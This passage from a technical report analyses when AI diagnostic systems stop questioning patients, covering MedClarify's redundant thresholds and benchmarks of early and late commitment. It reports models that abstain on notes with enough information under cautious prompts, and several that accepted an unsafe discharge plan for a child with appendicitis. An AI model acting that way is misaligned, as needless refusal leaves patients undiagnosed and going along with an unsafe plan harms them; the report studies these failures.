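| Hospital clinicians | 31 | 23 | 74% |
| Expert discussants | 40 | 29 | 73% |

When the program committed to a diagnosis, it was right about as often as the physicians, but it committed much less often. The numbers are too small to rank the three. The team also gave the program an advantage by excluding cases with a major diagnosis missing from the program's list of diseases.

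Some of the program's weaknesses affect any rule based on a lead. It couldn't withdraw a conclusion when contradictory evidence arrived. Like the Bayesian systems described earlier, it could also count the same evidence twice. People with high levels of conjugated bilirubin, a bile pigment, in their blood usually have bilirubin in their urine too, but the program counted both findings in full.

### Two diseases at once

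Suppose a patient has both pneumonia and heart failure, and the system gives them probabilities of 0.48 and 0.47, a gap of only 0.01. Because the calculation assumes a single disease, the probabilities must add up to 1, so each true disease limits the other's probability. Neither a probability threshold nor a gap threshold will end the questioning while the two probabilities stay this close.

The tie can also break in a misleading way. If the next three answers each favour pneumonia by 4 to 1 over everything else, the probability of pneumonia rises to 0.98 and the probability of heart failure falls to 0.015. The gap is now 0.97, so the system commits to pneumonia and nearly rules out heart failure, which the patient has. Raising the gap threshold would delay this error but not correct the assumption behind it.

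Test sets differ in how they score patients with more than one disease. In *Think Like a Doctor*, 23 of the 275 test patients have two diseases, and naming one of the two earns half credit. A system that gives only one diagnosis can therefore score at most 95.8%. In their test of MeDxAgent, Sanghvi and colleagues accept any one of a patient's true diagnoses as correct, so a system loses no credit for missing the others. In the interviews by Kesmen and colleagues, by contrast, most patients have several conditions.

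INTERNIST-1 treated two diseases as competitors if, together, they explained no more of the patient's findings than the better of them explained alone. Otherwise the two might coexist, and the 90-point test for one ignored the other's score. Pneumonia and heart failure, for example, would usually count as able to coexist, because each explains findings the other does not.

*Internist-I transcript* (Pople, 1982) illustrates this with the case of a man who had fever, jaundice and signs of kidney trouble, and who had been exposed to small mammals. The program narrowed the choice to leptospirosis, a bacterial infection that people catch from animals, and sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. After an answer about shaking chills, only leptospirosis remained on the displayed list. The program still required a wider lead over the hidden runner-up, which a positive antibody test provided.

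After concluding that the patient had leptospirosis, the program set aside the findings this explained and started again on the rest. It then concluded that the infection had reached the liver. It asked at least another 20 questions about the kidneys without reaching a conclusion. Choosing a diagnosis for one group of findings was therefore a separate decision from ending the consultation, and a single gap threshold doesn't distinguish between the two.

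### Two names for the same care

The gap can also be small because the leading diagnoses are similar diseases. Suppose influenza A has a probability of 0.46 and influenza B has 0.44. Questions about symptoms are unlikely to widen the 0.02 gap, since both cause much the same ones. If both need the same care, the system can use up its remaining turns on a distinction that makes no difference to the patient.

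Combining them as "influenza" gives a top-1 probability of 0.90. The other diseases share the remaining 0.10, so the gap is at least 0.80. A probability threshold of 0.90 would now end the questioning, whereas before the threshold would have had to be 0.46 or lower.

INTERNIST-1 kept a broader heading on its list for as long as the diseases under it explained the findings equally well. In MedClarify, by contrast, Wong and colleagues instruct the LLM to name specific diseases, such as "Guillain-Barré syndrome" rather than "peripheral neuropathy", which they consider too general. This makes the final answer more useful, but also makes near-duplicate diagnoses more likely to share the top of the list.

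MedClarify uses the chapters of ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, to account for related diseases when choosing questions, but its stopping rule compares individual diagnoses. Merging diagnoses from the same chapter wouldn't fix this, because the chapter on circulatory diseases contains both heart attacks and varicose veins, which need different care. To identify when a small gap is harmless, a system needs to group diagnoses by the care a patient would receive.

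### How MedClarify chooses its questions

At each turn, MedClarify's LLM lists five diagnoses and writes five possible questions. Four of these compare the leading diagnosis with one of the others, and are meant to draw out an answer that would refute the leading diagnosis and support the alternative. The fifth is meant to uncover diseases not yet on the list. This is a sensible precaution in a system with a gap threshold, because questions that only confirm the leading diagnosis could widen the gap without testing the alternatives.

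The LLM then imagines a "yes" and a "no" to each question and produces a new differential for both. MedClarify asks the question with the highest value of

0.5 × IG + 0.35 × Div + 0.15 × Con

IG is the information gain, the average fall in entropy over the two imagined answers, "yes" and "no". Div measures how unrelated the diagnoses after a "yes" are to those after a "no", using an LLM's estimates of how similar ICD-11 chapters are. Con favours questions that leave the differential less concentrated, to encourage exploration. Wong and colleagues found that overall performance changed little when they varied the three weights.

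MedClarify's IG gives "yes" and "no" equal weight however likely they are, while the expected information gain in MoBayes weights each answer by its probability. Suppose a "yes" would settle the diagnosis, a "no" would change nothing, and one patient in ten would say yes. IG would score the question at half the benefit of a settled diagnosis instead of a tenth, so it can overvalue questions that are unlikely to get a useful answer.

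### What MedClarify achieved

Wong and colleagues drew 170 of their 469 test cases from the Image Challenge of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), 129 from MediQ and 170 from MedQA. In the hardest version, MedClarify started with only the patient's demographic details and main symptom. A simulated patient had the full record, including examination and test results, and revealed one piece of it per question.

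The table compares MedClarify with an LLM that diagnosed immediately and a plain system that also asked questions but didn't score them. It shows how often the leading diagnosis was right with Llama 3.3 70B, averaged over five runs. The last column shows the LLM's accuracy when it read the complete record and asked nothing.

| Dataset | No questions | Plain questions | MedClarify | Complete record |
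|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM | 8.7% | 28.0% | 36.1% | 36.8% |
| MediQ | 26.0% | 41.2% | 46.1% | 50.4% |
| MedQA | 15.2% | 44.3% | 48.4% | 49.9% |

Averaged over the three datasets, MedClarify beat immediate diagnosis by 26.9 percentage points. Asking plain questions accounted for 21.2 points of that gain, and MedClarify added the other 5.7. On MediQ, MedClarify's gain over plain questions was 7.8 points with DeepSeek-R1 but only 2.3 with GPT-5.1, so it may help stronger models less.

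In one case, a 50-year-old man had severe lower chest pain. The plain system asked mostly about his heart, lungs and circulation, including two questions about differences in pulse or blood pressure between his arms. It diagnosed acute coronary syndrome. MedClarify also asked whether the pain spread to his back, whether he had vomited and whether he had drunk alcohol. It correctly diagnosed acute pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas.

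MedClarify finished on average only 2.2 points below the LLM with the complete record. With Llama, a higher turn limit could therefore add little unless the system also became better at using the answers. Results would probably be lower with real patients, because the simulated patients gave clear answers and could report laboratory findings. When Wong and colleagues hid one kind of information at a time, accuracy fell most without laboratory findings, by 19.8 points, compared with 7.2 without symptoms.

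MedClarify asked an average of 8.96 questions per case, and the plain system asked 9.81. The difference is less than one question, and both averages are close to the limit of ten.

### Why the 0.97 threshold makes no difference

MedClarify uses a limit of ten turns, a top-1 threshold of 0.97 and a gap threshold of 0.85, but the 0.97 threshold never changes when a dialogue ends. If the top diagnosis has a probability of at least 0.97, the second can have at most 0.03, so the gap is at least 0.94 and already exceeds its threshold.

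The probabilities add up to 1, so if the leading diagnosis has more than 0.97, the second-ranked diagnosis has less than 0.03. The gap between them is then more than 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94, well above the 0.85 threshold for the gap test. The gap test is therefore always met by the time the 0.97 test is, and removing the 0.97 test would not change the length of any dialogue.

The top-1 probability that the gap test requires depends on how the other diagnoses share the remainder. If a single rival has all of it, then p₂ = 1 − p₁, and

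p₁ − (1 − p₁) > 0.85 gives p₁ > 0.925

If the other four diagnoses on MedClarify's list share it equally, then p₂ = (1 − p₁)/4, and

p₁ − (1 − p₁)/4 > 0.85 gives p₁ > 0.88

The gap test is first met at a top-1 probability between 0.88 and 0.925, depending on how the remaining probability is split among the other diagnoses. An informative answer can push the probability past that point in one step, but the system never has to wait for 0.97. Even with perfect calibration, up to 12% of the diagnoses it commits to before the turn limit could be wrong, rather than the 3% that the 0.97 threshold suggests.

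In the chest-pain example from the start of the report, the second "yes" brings the gap to 0.914. MedClarify's thresholds would end the dialogue there, even though the top-1 probability is 0.944, below the 0.97 threshold.

Those figures do not include the temperature scaling described earlier. If the system applied it after both answers, the probability would be 0.905 and the gap 0.856, so the dialogue would still end after the second answer, but only narrowly. Scaling can delay stopping only through the gap test, because the 0.97 test is redundant.

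This leaves the gap and the turn limit as the only ways for a dialogue to end, and the published averages don't show how often each one ended it. An average of 8.96 could mean that 96% of dialogues ended after nine questions and 4% after eight, or that 88% ran to ten and the rest ended after one. The paper also describes the averages as the questions needed to reach the correct diagnosis, so they may leave out dialogues that ended in a wrong diagnosis. All six dialogues it prints, three from each system, have ten questions, but the turn limit may not have ended them, because a tenth answer can also push the gap past 0.85.

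If the probabilities were calibrated, at least 88% of the diagnoses that passed the gap test would be right. MedClarify was right in about 44% of cases overall, so at most half of its diagnoses could have passed the test with that accuracy. Either at least half the dialogues reached the turn limit without passing the gap test, or the test accepted more wrong diagnoses than calibrated probabilities would allow.

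### Joining the tests with "or" and "and"

The same reasoning applies to any thresholds τ and δ, as long as the probabilities add up to 1. For a given top-1 probability, the gap is smallest when one rival has the whole remainder and largest when all the rivals share it equally. With K candidates,

2p₁ − 1 ≤ p₁ − p₂ ≤ p₁ − (1 − p₁)/(K − 1)

A system that joins the tests with "or" stops when it reaches either threshold. If δ is at most 2τ − 1, a top-1 probability of at least τ guarantees a gap of at least δ, so the top-1 test is redundant. This is the case in MedClarify, where δ is 0.85 and 2τ − 1 is 2 × 0.97 − 1 = 0.94.

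A system that joins the probability and gap tests with "and" stops only when both thresholds are reached. With the same values, the gap test becomes the redundant one, because it is always satisfied by the time the top-1 probability reaches τ. Changing MedClarify's "or" to "and" would therefore reduce the two tests to a single probability threshold of 0.97, and the chest-pain patient would have to answer at least one more question.

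If δ is high enough, the redundancy runs the other way, because a gap that large guarantees a top-1 probability of at least τ. Both tests matter only when δ lies between these limits:

| Top-1 threshold τ | Both tests matter with 5 candidates if δ is between | With 49 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 and 0.50 | 0.20 and 0.59 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 and 0.69 | 0.50 and 0.74 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 and 0.875 | 0.80 and 0.90 |
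| 0.97 | 0.94 and 0.96 | 0.94 and 0.97 |

With only two candidates, the gap is always exactly 2p₁ − 1, so the two tests are the same test on different scales and the range disappears. At a top-1 threshold of 0.97 the range is very narrow, so a designer who picks two plausible thresholds will probably end up with one test that has no effect. The gap is most useful as a second criterion when the top-1 threshold is low. A rule that requires a probability of at least 0.60 and a gap of at least 0.40 would accept the scattered differential from the start of this section and reject the close race.

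Both tests matter when there are five candidates, the top-1 threshold τ is 0.90 and the gap threshold δ is 0.85. A differential of 0.90 and 0.10 passes the top-1 test but fails the gap test, because its gap is only 0.80. A differential of 0.89, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.02 fails the top-1 test but passes the gap test with a gap of 0.86. The dialogue would stop in both cases if the rule required either test, but would continue if it required both.

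Stopping when either the probability or the confidence gap passes its threshold can only shorten dialogues compared with using one test, and it gives a noisy score another way to trigger a false stop. Requiring both to pass can only lengthen dialogues, so more patients reach the turn limit. It also protects against false stops less than it seems to, because both measures depend on the top-1 probability, and an LLM that overrates its leading diagnosis will raise that probability and widen the gap at the same time.

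This arithmetic applies only to scores that must add up to 1. If an LLM instead grades two diagnoses separately at 0.98 and 0.90, the top score passes the 0.97 threshold but the gap is only 0.08. Requiring both tests would then be stricter than requiring the threshold alone.

A turn limit works as an "or", since reaching it ends the questioning whatever the probabilities are. A warm-up works as an "and", because the system needs both enough turns and enough confidence before it can stop. MoBayes uses both a turn limit and a warm-up. MeDxAgent has a turn limit but no warm-up. When a dialogue reaches the limit, Sanghvi and colleagues take the diagnosis with the highest confidence from the last turn.

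*MedKGI* combines its turn limit with the stagnation test described earlier, which can end questioning in some cases where a gap test can't. If two diagnoses were stuck at 0.48 and 0.47, the gap between them would never pass a threshold of 0.85, but the set of candidates would stay the same from turn to turn. The stagnation test could then prevent further fruitless questions, though a final answer that named only one of the two diagnoses could still be incomplete.

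### A stop recommendation in a commercial product

Infermedica sells software that other companies build into symptom checkers. Its technical documentation page *Diagnosis* describes an interview in which the customer's app sends all the evidence collected so far and receives the next question, a ranked list of conditions and, usually, a field called `should_stop`. The app should end the interview when this field is "true".

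A heuristic sets this value based on the number of questions asked and the confidence in the current results. The documentation gives no thresholds and doesn't specify whether confidence means the leading probability, a gap or something else. Its general advice is to consider the number of answers and the probability of the "top conditions". The recommendation appears only if the app has marked at least one symptom as the patient's initial complaint. Marking it helps the software estimate how far the interview has progressed.

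In Infermedica's example response, an outer-ear infection has a score of 0.1654, earwax blockage 0.1113 and a viral throat infection 0.0648. The gap between the top two is 0.054, and `should_stop` is false. Infermedica calls these scores probabilities but defines them as a match between the reported evidence and the conditions in its model, so a customer shouldn't assume they are calibrated.

A customer who wanted to add a gap threshold would also have trouble calculating the gap early in the interview. To prevent others from reverse-engineering its models, the company returns only one condition when the app has sent fewer than three pieces of evidence, and up to 20 when it has sent three or more. Until then, only the company's own software can compare the leading condition with the others.

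The length of the interview also depends on its purpose. The default mode balances length against the accuracy of the list of conditions. A separate triage mode prioritizes a safe recommendation about how urgently the patient needs care, and ends the interview early if there are signs of a possible emergency.

The app, however, controls when the interview ends. Infermedica strongly recommends following `should_stop` in most cases but lets customers continue past it. According to Infermedica's customer page *Why is the interview in my implementation so long?*, some customers don't notice the field and keep asking questions until the service has none left. The patient's interview then runs too long, even though the software recommended stopping in time.

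## How often models commit too early or too late

Physicians also commit too early. *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) examined 100 cases of diagnostic error and found that the most common single cause was premature closure, defined as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Because the study included only cases with errors, it doesn't show how often physicians close a case too early. *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker and colleagues, 2023) estimated that misdiagnosed diseases kill or permanently disable about 795,000 Americans a year, but the share of this harm caused by premature closure is unknown.

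By Graber's definition, a doctor can close a case and still keep asking questions, if the questions only serve a diagnosis already chosen. Most tests of language models measure only when the model gives its answer. In the studies below, the model chooses when to answer, without a probability or confidence-gap threshold. Newer models have since replaced many of those tested, so the figures are better evidence of the kinds of error than of current error rates.

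### One observation at a time

The most detailed measurement comes from MedEVM, a benchmark that Feng and colleagues published in September 2026. It uses 1,050 case reports from medical journals and reveals each case one observation at a time until the model commits to one of ten diagnoses.

The team started with 75,434 reports. GPT-5.4 wrote nine plausible wrong diagnoses for each suitable case, and the team discarded cases that were too easy. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 marked the sufficiency boundary. A fourth model then had to confirm their unanimous choice in three separate checks.

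In one case, a 56-year-old man has been losing hearing in his right ear for a year. By the eighth observation, a surgeon has found clay-like material in the middle ear, but a rival diagnosis is still possible. The ninth observation, branching fungal threads seen under a microscope, identifies a fungus ball. Most cases take longer. On average, the boundary falls at observation 21 of about 26, probably because case reports tend to put the decisive scan or biopsy near the end.

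The table shows when nine models answered, as a percentage of cases. The last column shows how often the models answered early when they reasoned in writing before acting, which the team tested on seven of them.

| Model | Early | At the boundary | Late | No answer | Early, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 99.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 79 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 99.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 35 | 37 | 10 | 18 | 99.6 |
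| Qwen3 235B | 50 | 38 | 7 | 5 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 41 | 43 | 6 | 10 | 94.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 37 | 46 | 9 | 9 | 94.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 25 | 27 | 11 | 37 | 97.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16 | 44 | 7 | 34 | not tested |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 44 | 8 | 31 | not tested |

Every model answered at the boundary in fewer than half the cases. The models with the fewest early answers also left the most cases unanswered. Late answers look rare partly because only about four observations remain after the boundary, so a model that waits soon runs out of evidence and the case counts as unanswered. In a live dialogue, the same delay would probably lead to extra questions.

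Claude Opus 4.8 is the extreme case. In a separate experiment in the same paper, it answered early in 11% of cases and never answered in 60%, although it had helped to mark the boundaries. Marking a boundary with the whole sequence in view seems easier than recognising it when it arrives. In the same experiment, Kimi K2.6 answered early in 50% of cases, compared with 17% in the table, so a model's rate can depend heavily on the set-up.

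Imprecise boundaries explain some of the early answers. If answers within two turns of the boundary count as on time, the early rate falls from 37% to 21% for Qwen3.8 27B and from 17% to 11% for Kimi K2.6. Qwen3 8B stays at 96%.

### Reasoning first made it worse

With reasoning switched on, all seven models answered early in at least 94% of cases. Accuracy among the answered cases fell from 71% to 29% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 73% to 37% for Qwen3.8 27B. The four Qwen3 models scored between 11% and 17%, compared with 10% for choosing at random among ten diagnoses. They probably answered after the first few observations, when they may have had little more than the patient's age, sex and main complaint.

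The experiment doesn't show why this happened. Perhaps writing out the reasons for a diagnosis makes a model more inclined to give it. The effect isn't universal, though. Presacan and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on psychiatric notes, including cases with too little information for a diagnosis. It gave one anyway in 24% of those cases without reasoning first, 19% with a short reasoning allowance and 23% with a long one.

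### When a correct answer counts as an error

MedEVM counts a correct diagnosis before the boundary as a timing error because other patients with the same evidence so far could have a different disease. Suppose ten patients share the first eight observations of the man with hearing loss, and six of them have a fungus ball. A model that diagnoses a fungus ball at that point makes the same decision on the same evidence each time, but is right for six patients and wrong for four. The six correct diagnoses count toward its accuracy, while all ten count as timing errors.

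The timing measure is also stricter than any practical probability threshold, because the boundary requires the evidence to exclude all nine rival diagnoses. A perfectly calibrated system that stopped at τ = 0.95 would be right for at least 95% of the patients it diagnosed, but MedEVM would still record a timing error whenever a rival diagnosis remained possible.

Under the instructions, models should wait until the evidence rules out every other candidate, but should also answer once they can exclude the alternatives with "adequate confidence". This is slightly ambiguous, so some early answers may have been reasonable guesses. Most were not, since only 10% to 47% of them were correct, depending on the model.

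Case reports probably make early answers look worse than they would in a clinic. Doctors tend to publish unusual cases, in which the obvious first guess is often wrong. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their mix of diseases doesn't match routine care. The models also couldn't choose which questions to ask, because the evidence arrived in a fixed order.

The boundaries are based mainly on LLMs' judgement. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds reviewed 200 of the cases, and the majority view was that 94% were accurately annotated. This is reassuring, but they were assessing boundaries the models had already proposed, which may have influenced them. Their own placements of the boundary typically differed by about one turn.

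### Blocking early answers

To test whether early answers cause wrong diagnoses, the team reran every case that a model had answered early. The program treated any answer before the boundary as a decision to wait, left it out of the conversation, and supplied the next observation. From the boundary onwards, the model could answer or keep waiting.

| Model | Cases answered early | Accuracy originally | Accuracy with blocking | Gain over all 1,050 cases |
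|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 1,041 | 10.4% | 55.6% | 44.9 points |
| Qwen3 14B | 825 | 19.4% | 67.8% | 38.0 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 371 | 32.6% | 62.3% | 10.5 points |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 384 | 47.1% | 82.8% | 13.0 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 258 | 37.2% | 69.4% | 7.9 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 178 | 45.5% | 77.0% | 5.3 points |

Across all nine models, accuracy on the affected cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points. Blocking turned 33% to 51% of these cases from wrong to right and 2% to 6% from right to wrong. Some cases became wrong because the model then never gave a diagnosis. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, gave none in 20% of its affected cases.

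When a model answered exactly one turn before the boundary, its answer was correct 20 to 33 percentage points less often than its leading diagnosis after one more observation.

This is good evidence that committing early makes the model miss correct diagnoses it could have reached. It doesn't show that a practical rule would recover them, because the program had access to the boundary's location. The nearest practical equivalent is a warm-up, but a fixed warm-up would be too short for some patients and too long for others.

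The model also received the decisive evidence without asking for it. In CLIMB, where models had to find the evidence by asking questions, forcing them to continue brought no improvement. Waiting is therefore most likely to help when informative evidence, such as a test result, is already on its way.

### The order of the evidence, and evidence that misleads

Feng and colleagues also shuffled the observations before the boundary without changing their content. This altered the final outcome in 29% to 53% of comparisons, depending on the model. An outcome counted as altered if the model gave a different diagnosis or if it answered in only one of the two orders.

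Part of this is general instability rather than a response to the order of the evidence. Reassigning only the letters A to J among the ten diagnoses changed 10% to 29% of outcomes. But order did affect when models answered. Where both orders reached the boundary, the models' probabilities there were nearly the same, yet the final outcomes differed in 6% to 21% of cases for eight of the nine models.

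A system that multiplies fixed likelihoods using Bayes' rule gets the same probabilities from the same answers in any order, but the order can change when it stops. If the answers favouring a wrong diagnosis come first, that diagnosis may cross the threshold before the system receives the contrary answers.

For each of 318 cases, the team invented weak and strong findings that pointed to one particular wrong diagnosis. For the man with the fungus ball, the strong finding was a test result suggesting fluid behind the eardrum. When presented early, strong misleading findings lowered accuracy by 7 to 27 percentage points more than weak ones did for every model except Qwen3 8B, which was barely affected, probably because it had usually answered already. These figures exclude any harm the weak findings did, so the full effect of misleading evidence may be larger.

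When the strong finding arrived just after a model reached the boundary, the correct diagnosis ended up in the lead 4 to 18 percentage points less often than with the weak finding. Stopping late can therefore reduce accuracy as well as take longer, since each extra question is another chance to receive a misleading answer.

### Asking for the diagnosis first or last

*Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* tests early commitment by changing when the model receives the diagnostic question. The study splits 1,035 exam-style cases into pieces and gives them to 11 models. In one version, the question and answer options come first, with an instruction to wait for enough information before answering, and the model can revise its answer later. In the other, the question comes after all the evidence.

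These are the accuracies for four of the models on the 600 cases drawn from MedQA, a set of US licensing-exam questions:

| Model | First answer | Last answer | Question asked last | Whole case at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 93.2% | 91.2% | 94.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 73.1% | 76.4% | 75.6% | 78.3% |
| Med42 70B | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |

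When the question came first, MedGemma 27B never answered in 50% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 22%, so the first two columns must exclude cases with no answer. The accuracies therefore don't reflect the cases that these models left unanswered by waiting.

GPT-5-mini's early answers did no lasting damage when it could revise them. It changed 20.0% of its answers from wrong to right and only 1.7% from right to wrong. It could not make those corrections in a dialogue that ends at the first commitment. Med42 70B's last answer, however, was 11 points less accurate than when the question came last, which suggests that committing early also made it worse at using later evidence.

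Med42 70B, a model specialised for medicine, answered 99.9% of cases after seeing only the question and options, before any information about the patient. GPT-5-mini did so in 5.9% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 3.7%. In cases with nine turns, GPT-5-mini first answered at turn 3.7 on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at turn 6.5. The paper's headline figure, that over 55% of answers came within the first two turns, appears to describe GPT-5-mini alone, not an average for all 11 models.

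Laboratory results seemed to prompt GPT-5-mini to answer. It gave its first answer at the turn when the results arrived in 75% of cases if that was turn 2 of 10, 14% if it was turn 5, and 8% if it was turn 10. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because a model that has already answered by turn 4 can't give its first answer at turn 5. The percentages are also consistent with a sample of only 36 cases, although the paper describes a pool of 249 with laboratory findings. A tendency to answer as soon as results arrive is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

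### Answering when no option is right

A model can also commit to an answer when waiting could not make it correct. Handler and colleagues removed the correct option from 250 MedQA questions and mixed them with 250 intact ones. They tested five models, which could choose an answer or abstain. The study also used 191 queries that physicians designed to draw out unsafe answers and 861 questions from HealthBench, a public set of health conversations with physician-written scoring criteria.

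Each model completed the tasks once with an ordinary prompt and once with a safety prompt. For the exam questions, the safety prompt told the model to abstain unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct. The table gives the percentage of premature answers with each prompt.

| Model | Correct option removed | HealthBench | Adversarial queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64 → 42 | 21 → 16 | 74 → 54 |
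| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81 → 65 | 25 → 19 | 59 → 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 → 48 | 34 → 28 | 77 → 62 |
| Grok 3 | 75 → 29 | 24 → 16 | 90 → 76 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78 → 53 | 45 → 38 | 91 → 82 |

Results were similar on a set of African medical exam questions, where models gave false answers to 53% to 82% of the altered questions under the ordinary prompt. The safety prompt helped in every case. Grok 3 improved most on the exam questions but also became less accurate on the intact ones, while the other four models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on those.

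One adversarial query described a five-year-old with three days of pain in the lower right abdomen, fever and several signs of appendicitis, and asked for notes discharging the child with oral antibiotics. Four of the five models accepted the plan. Some of them named appendicitis as the likely cause and still committed to the discharge, an unsafe action that a test of diagnostic accuracy would miss.

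On HealthBench, models answered prematurely 73% to 96% of the time when a question lacked important context but showed no sign of danger, and 5% to 36% of the time when it lacked context and might be urgent. Handler and colleagues conclude that models respond to signs of danger more readily than to missing information. That may be true, but the two groups of questions had different standards. A reply to a low-risk question had to seek clarification, while a reply to a possibly urgent one had to direct the patient to appropriate care. The ordinary prompt also included an instruction to give a "clear, direct" response, which discourages asking questions first.

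Two of the tested models also scored the open-ended replies. GPT-5.4, which supplied the main scores, had the lowest HealthBench rate under the ordinary prompt, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

The exam prompt also called for a confidence score from 0 to 1. The study's results include only counts of answers and abstentions, so they don't show whether a confidence threshold would have caught the false answers.

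### Cautious prompts produce missed diagnoses

Telling a model to be careful can also make it abstain when it shouldn't. Safe-Psych, the psychiatric benchmark by Presacan and colleagues, measures both errors. In one test, models read the whole note and had permission to abstain. These are averages over five runs:

| Model | Diagnosed despite too little information | Abstained despite enough information |
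|---|---|---|
| Med42 8B | 92% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 14% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69% | 21% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 24% | 58% |

Mistral makes far fewer unsupported diagnoses than GPT-5.4 in the first column, but notes with too little information are uncommon. Suppose they make up 10 of every 100 notes. GPT-5.4 would diagnose 7 of those 10 and abstain on about 13 of the other 90. Mistral would diagnose 2 of the 10 and abstain on about 52 of the 90. It would therefore make five fewer unsupported diagnoses than GPT-5.4 but miss about 39 more supported ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens to the patients left undiagnosed.

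In another test, the models received the notes one section at a time. With a neutral prompt, they made most diagnoses before the section at which the psychiatrists judged the information sufficient. However, the prompt told them to give a diagnosis at every step, so they were partly following instructions. Even so, among the notes where the psychiatrists wanted more information after the first section, Claude Opus 4.6 requested it in over half, GPT-5.4 in about a quarter and Gemini 2.5 Flash in fewer than 10%.

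With a cautious prompt to request more information whenever it might change the diagnosis, the models made substantially fewer premature diagnoses and more timely ones, but they never gave a diagnosis for many notes. The prompt shifted the balance between the two errors but did not remove the trade-off.

Safe-Psych's boundaries are probably too early, if anything. The psychiatrists had read the whole note before choosing a section, and when they chose different ones, the team used the earlier one. A diagnosis that is premature by this lenient standard would probably also be premature by a stricter one. MedEVM's boundaries are, if anything, too late, because they require every rival diagnosis to be ruled out. Early commitment was common under both definitions, so the choice of boundary is unlikely to fully explain it.

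### Interviews that run on

Late stopping is easier to see when the model has to ask the questions. In *DIPSY*, Shin, Kang and colleagues (2026) had five LLMs interview 345 simulated psychiatric patients covering 23 disorders. Each patient answered from a hidden profile and revealed at most one item per question. The interviewing model updated its list of candidate diagnoses after every answer and chose when to stop, up to a limit of 20 turns. The team ran the study twice, with a different LLM playing the patients each time.

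| Interviewer | Turns, GPT-5.6 as patient | Accuracy | Turns, Gemini 3.1 Pro as patient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.4 | 75.9% | 6.9 | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 73.9% | 10.6 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7.3 | 71.1% | 6.2 | 73.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 11.5 | 46.1% | 10.4 | 50.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4 | 41.5% | 18.9 | 45.8% |

GPT-5.4 took about twice as many turns as Gemini 3.8 Flash in the first run and was 3 percentage points more accurate. In the second run, it took 4 more turns and was 4 percentage points less accurate. With the extra questions, it gathered somewhat more of the evidence that the formal diagnostic criteria require, but its accuracy did not consistently improve. Llama 3.3 70B used nearly all its turns and was the least accurate of the five models.

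Shin and colleagues describe an interview in which GPT-5.4 questioned a patient with generalised anxiety disorder. From turn 5, its candidate diagnoses matched those the evidence supported, but it kept asking questions until turn 20. Many of the later questions didn't help separate the remaining candidates. Gemini 3.8 Flash diagnosed another patient with the same disorder in seven turns.

The long interview is an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Asking some questions after the list has settled can also be reasonable, because psychiatric diagnoses depend on how long symptoms have lasted and how much they disrupt the patient's life.

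Another interview shows premature closure in Graber's sense. By turn 7, Qwen3 235B had narrowed its list to major depression. At turn 9, the patient described taking on extra work and sending people unsolicited ideas, which pointed to bipolar II disorder, the correct diagnosis. The model kept asking about depression and then diagnosed it. It had gathered enough evidence for depression but had stopped considering other diagnoses.

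In 19% of Qwen3 235B's interviews and 30% of Llama 3.3 70B's, the final diagnosis was wrong even though the evidence the model had collected supported it. A model can therefore conduct a long interview and still commit to a diagnosis too early. A minimum number of turns would not prevent this unless the model also asked questions that could prove its leading diagnosis wrong.

### What this implies for numerical rules

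These studies show that LLMs are often poor at deciding when to answer. None of them applied a probability or gap threshold, so they don't give an error rate for a system that uses one. MedEVM comes closest because it recorded the probability each model gave to each of the ten diagnoses after every observation, based on the token probabilities of the answer letters.

Some of these measurements support using a numerical rule. In cases that reached the boundary, the average probability given to the correct diagnosis at that point ranged from 0.70 to 0.86 across models, yet some models kept waiting. A low enough threshold could have ended some of those cases on time, but a threshold of 0.95 would probably have prolonged many of them too.

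The results are much less favourable with reasoning switched on. The confidence gap averaged at least 0.99 across all measured turns for each of the six Qwen models, so the top-1 probability was also close to 1. Qwen3.8 27B had an expected calibration error of 0.74, which implies that its leading diagnosis was right only about a quarter of the time. MedClarify's thresholds, a probability of 0.97 or a gap of 0.85, would have ended almost all of those cases immediately. Requiring both thresholds would have made almost no difference.

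The team measured these probabilities after the model had written out its reasoning, which had often already settled on a diagnosis. This may explain part of the overconfidence, since the scores may reflect how likely the model was to repeat a conclusion it had already reached, rather than how well the evidence supported it. Sampling several lines of reasoning separately and counting how often they reach the same diagnosis might give a lower and more useful score. But calibration was poor even without reasoning, with errors of 0.31 to 0.78 across the seven models.

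Poorly calibrated scores can still help identify wrong answers. Feng and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict which submitted diagnoses were wrong, using the top-1 probability, the confidence gap, the entropy and how far the case had progressed. The AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.81 across the nine LLMs. Adding the LLM's probability of answering rather than waiting, and how much its confidence had just changed, raised the range to between 0.72 and 0.85. Qwen3 14B showed the largest gain, and two LLMs showed none.

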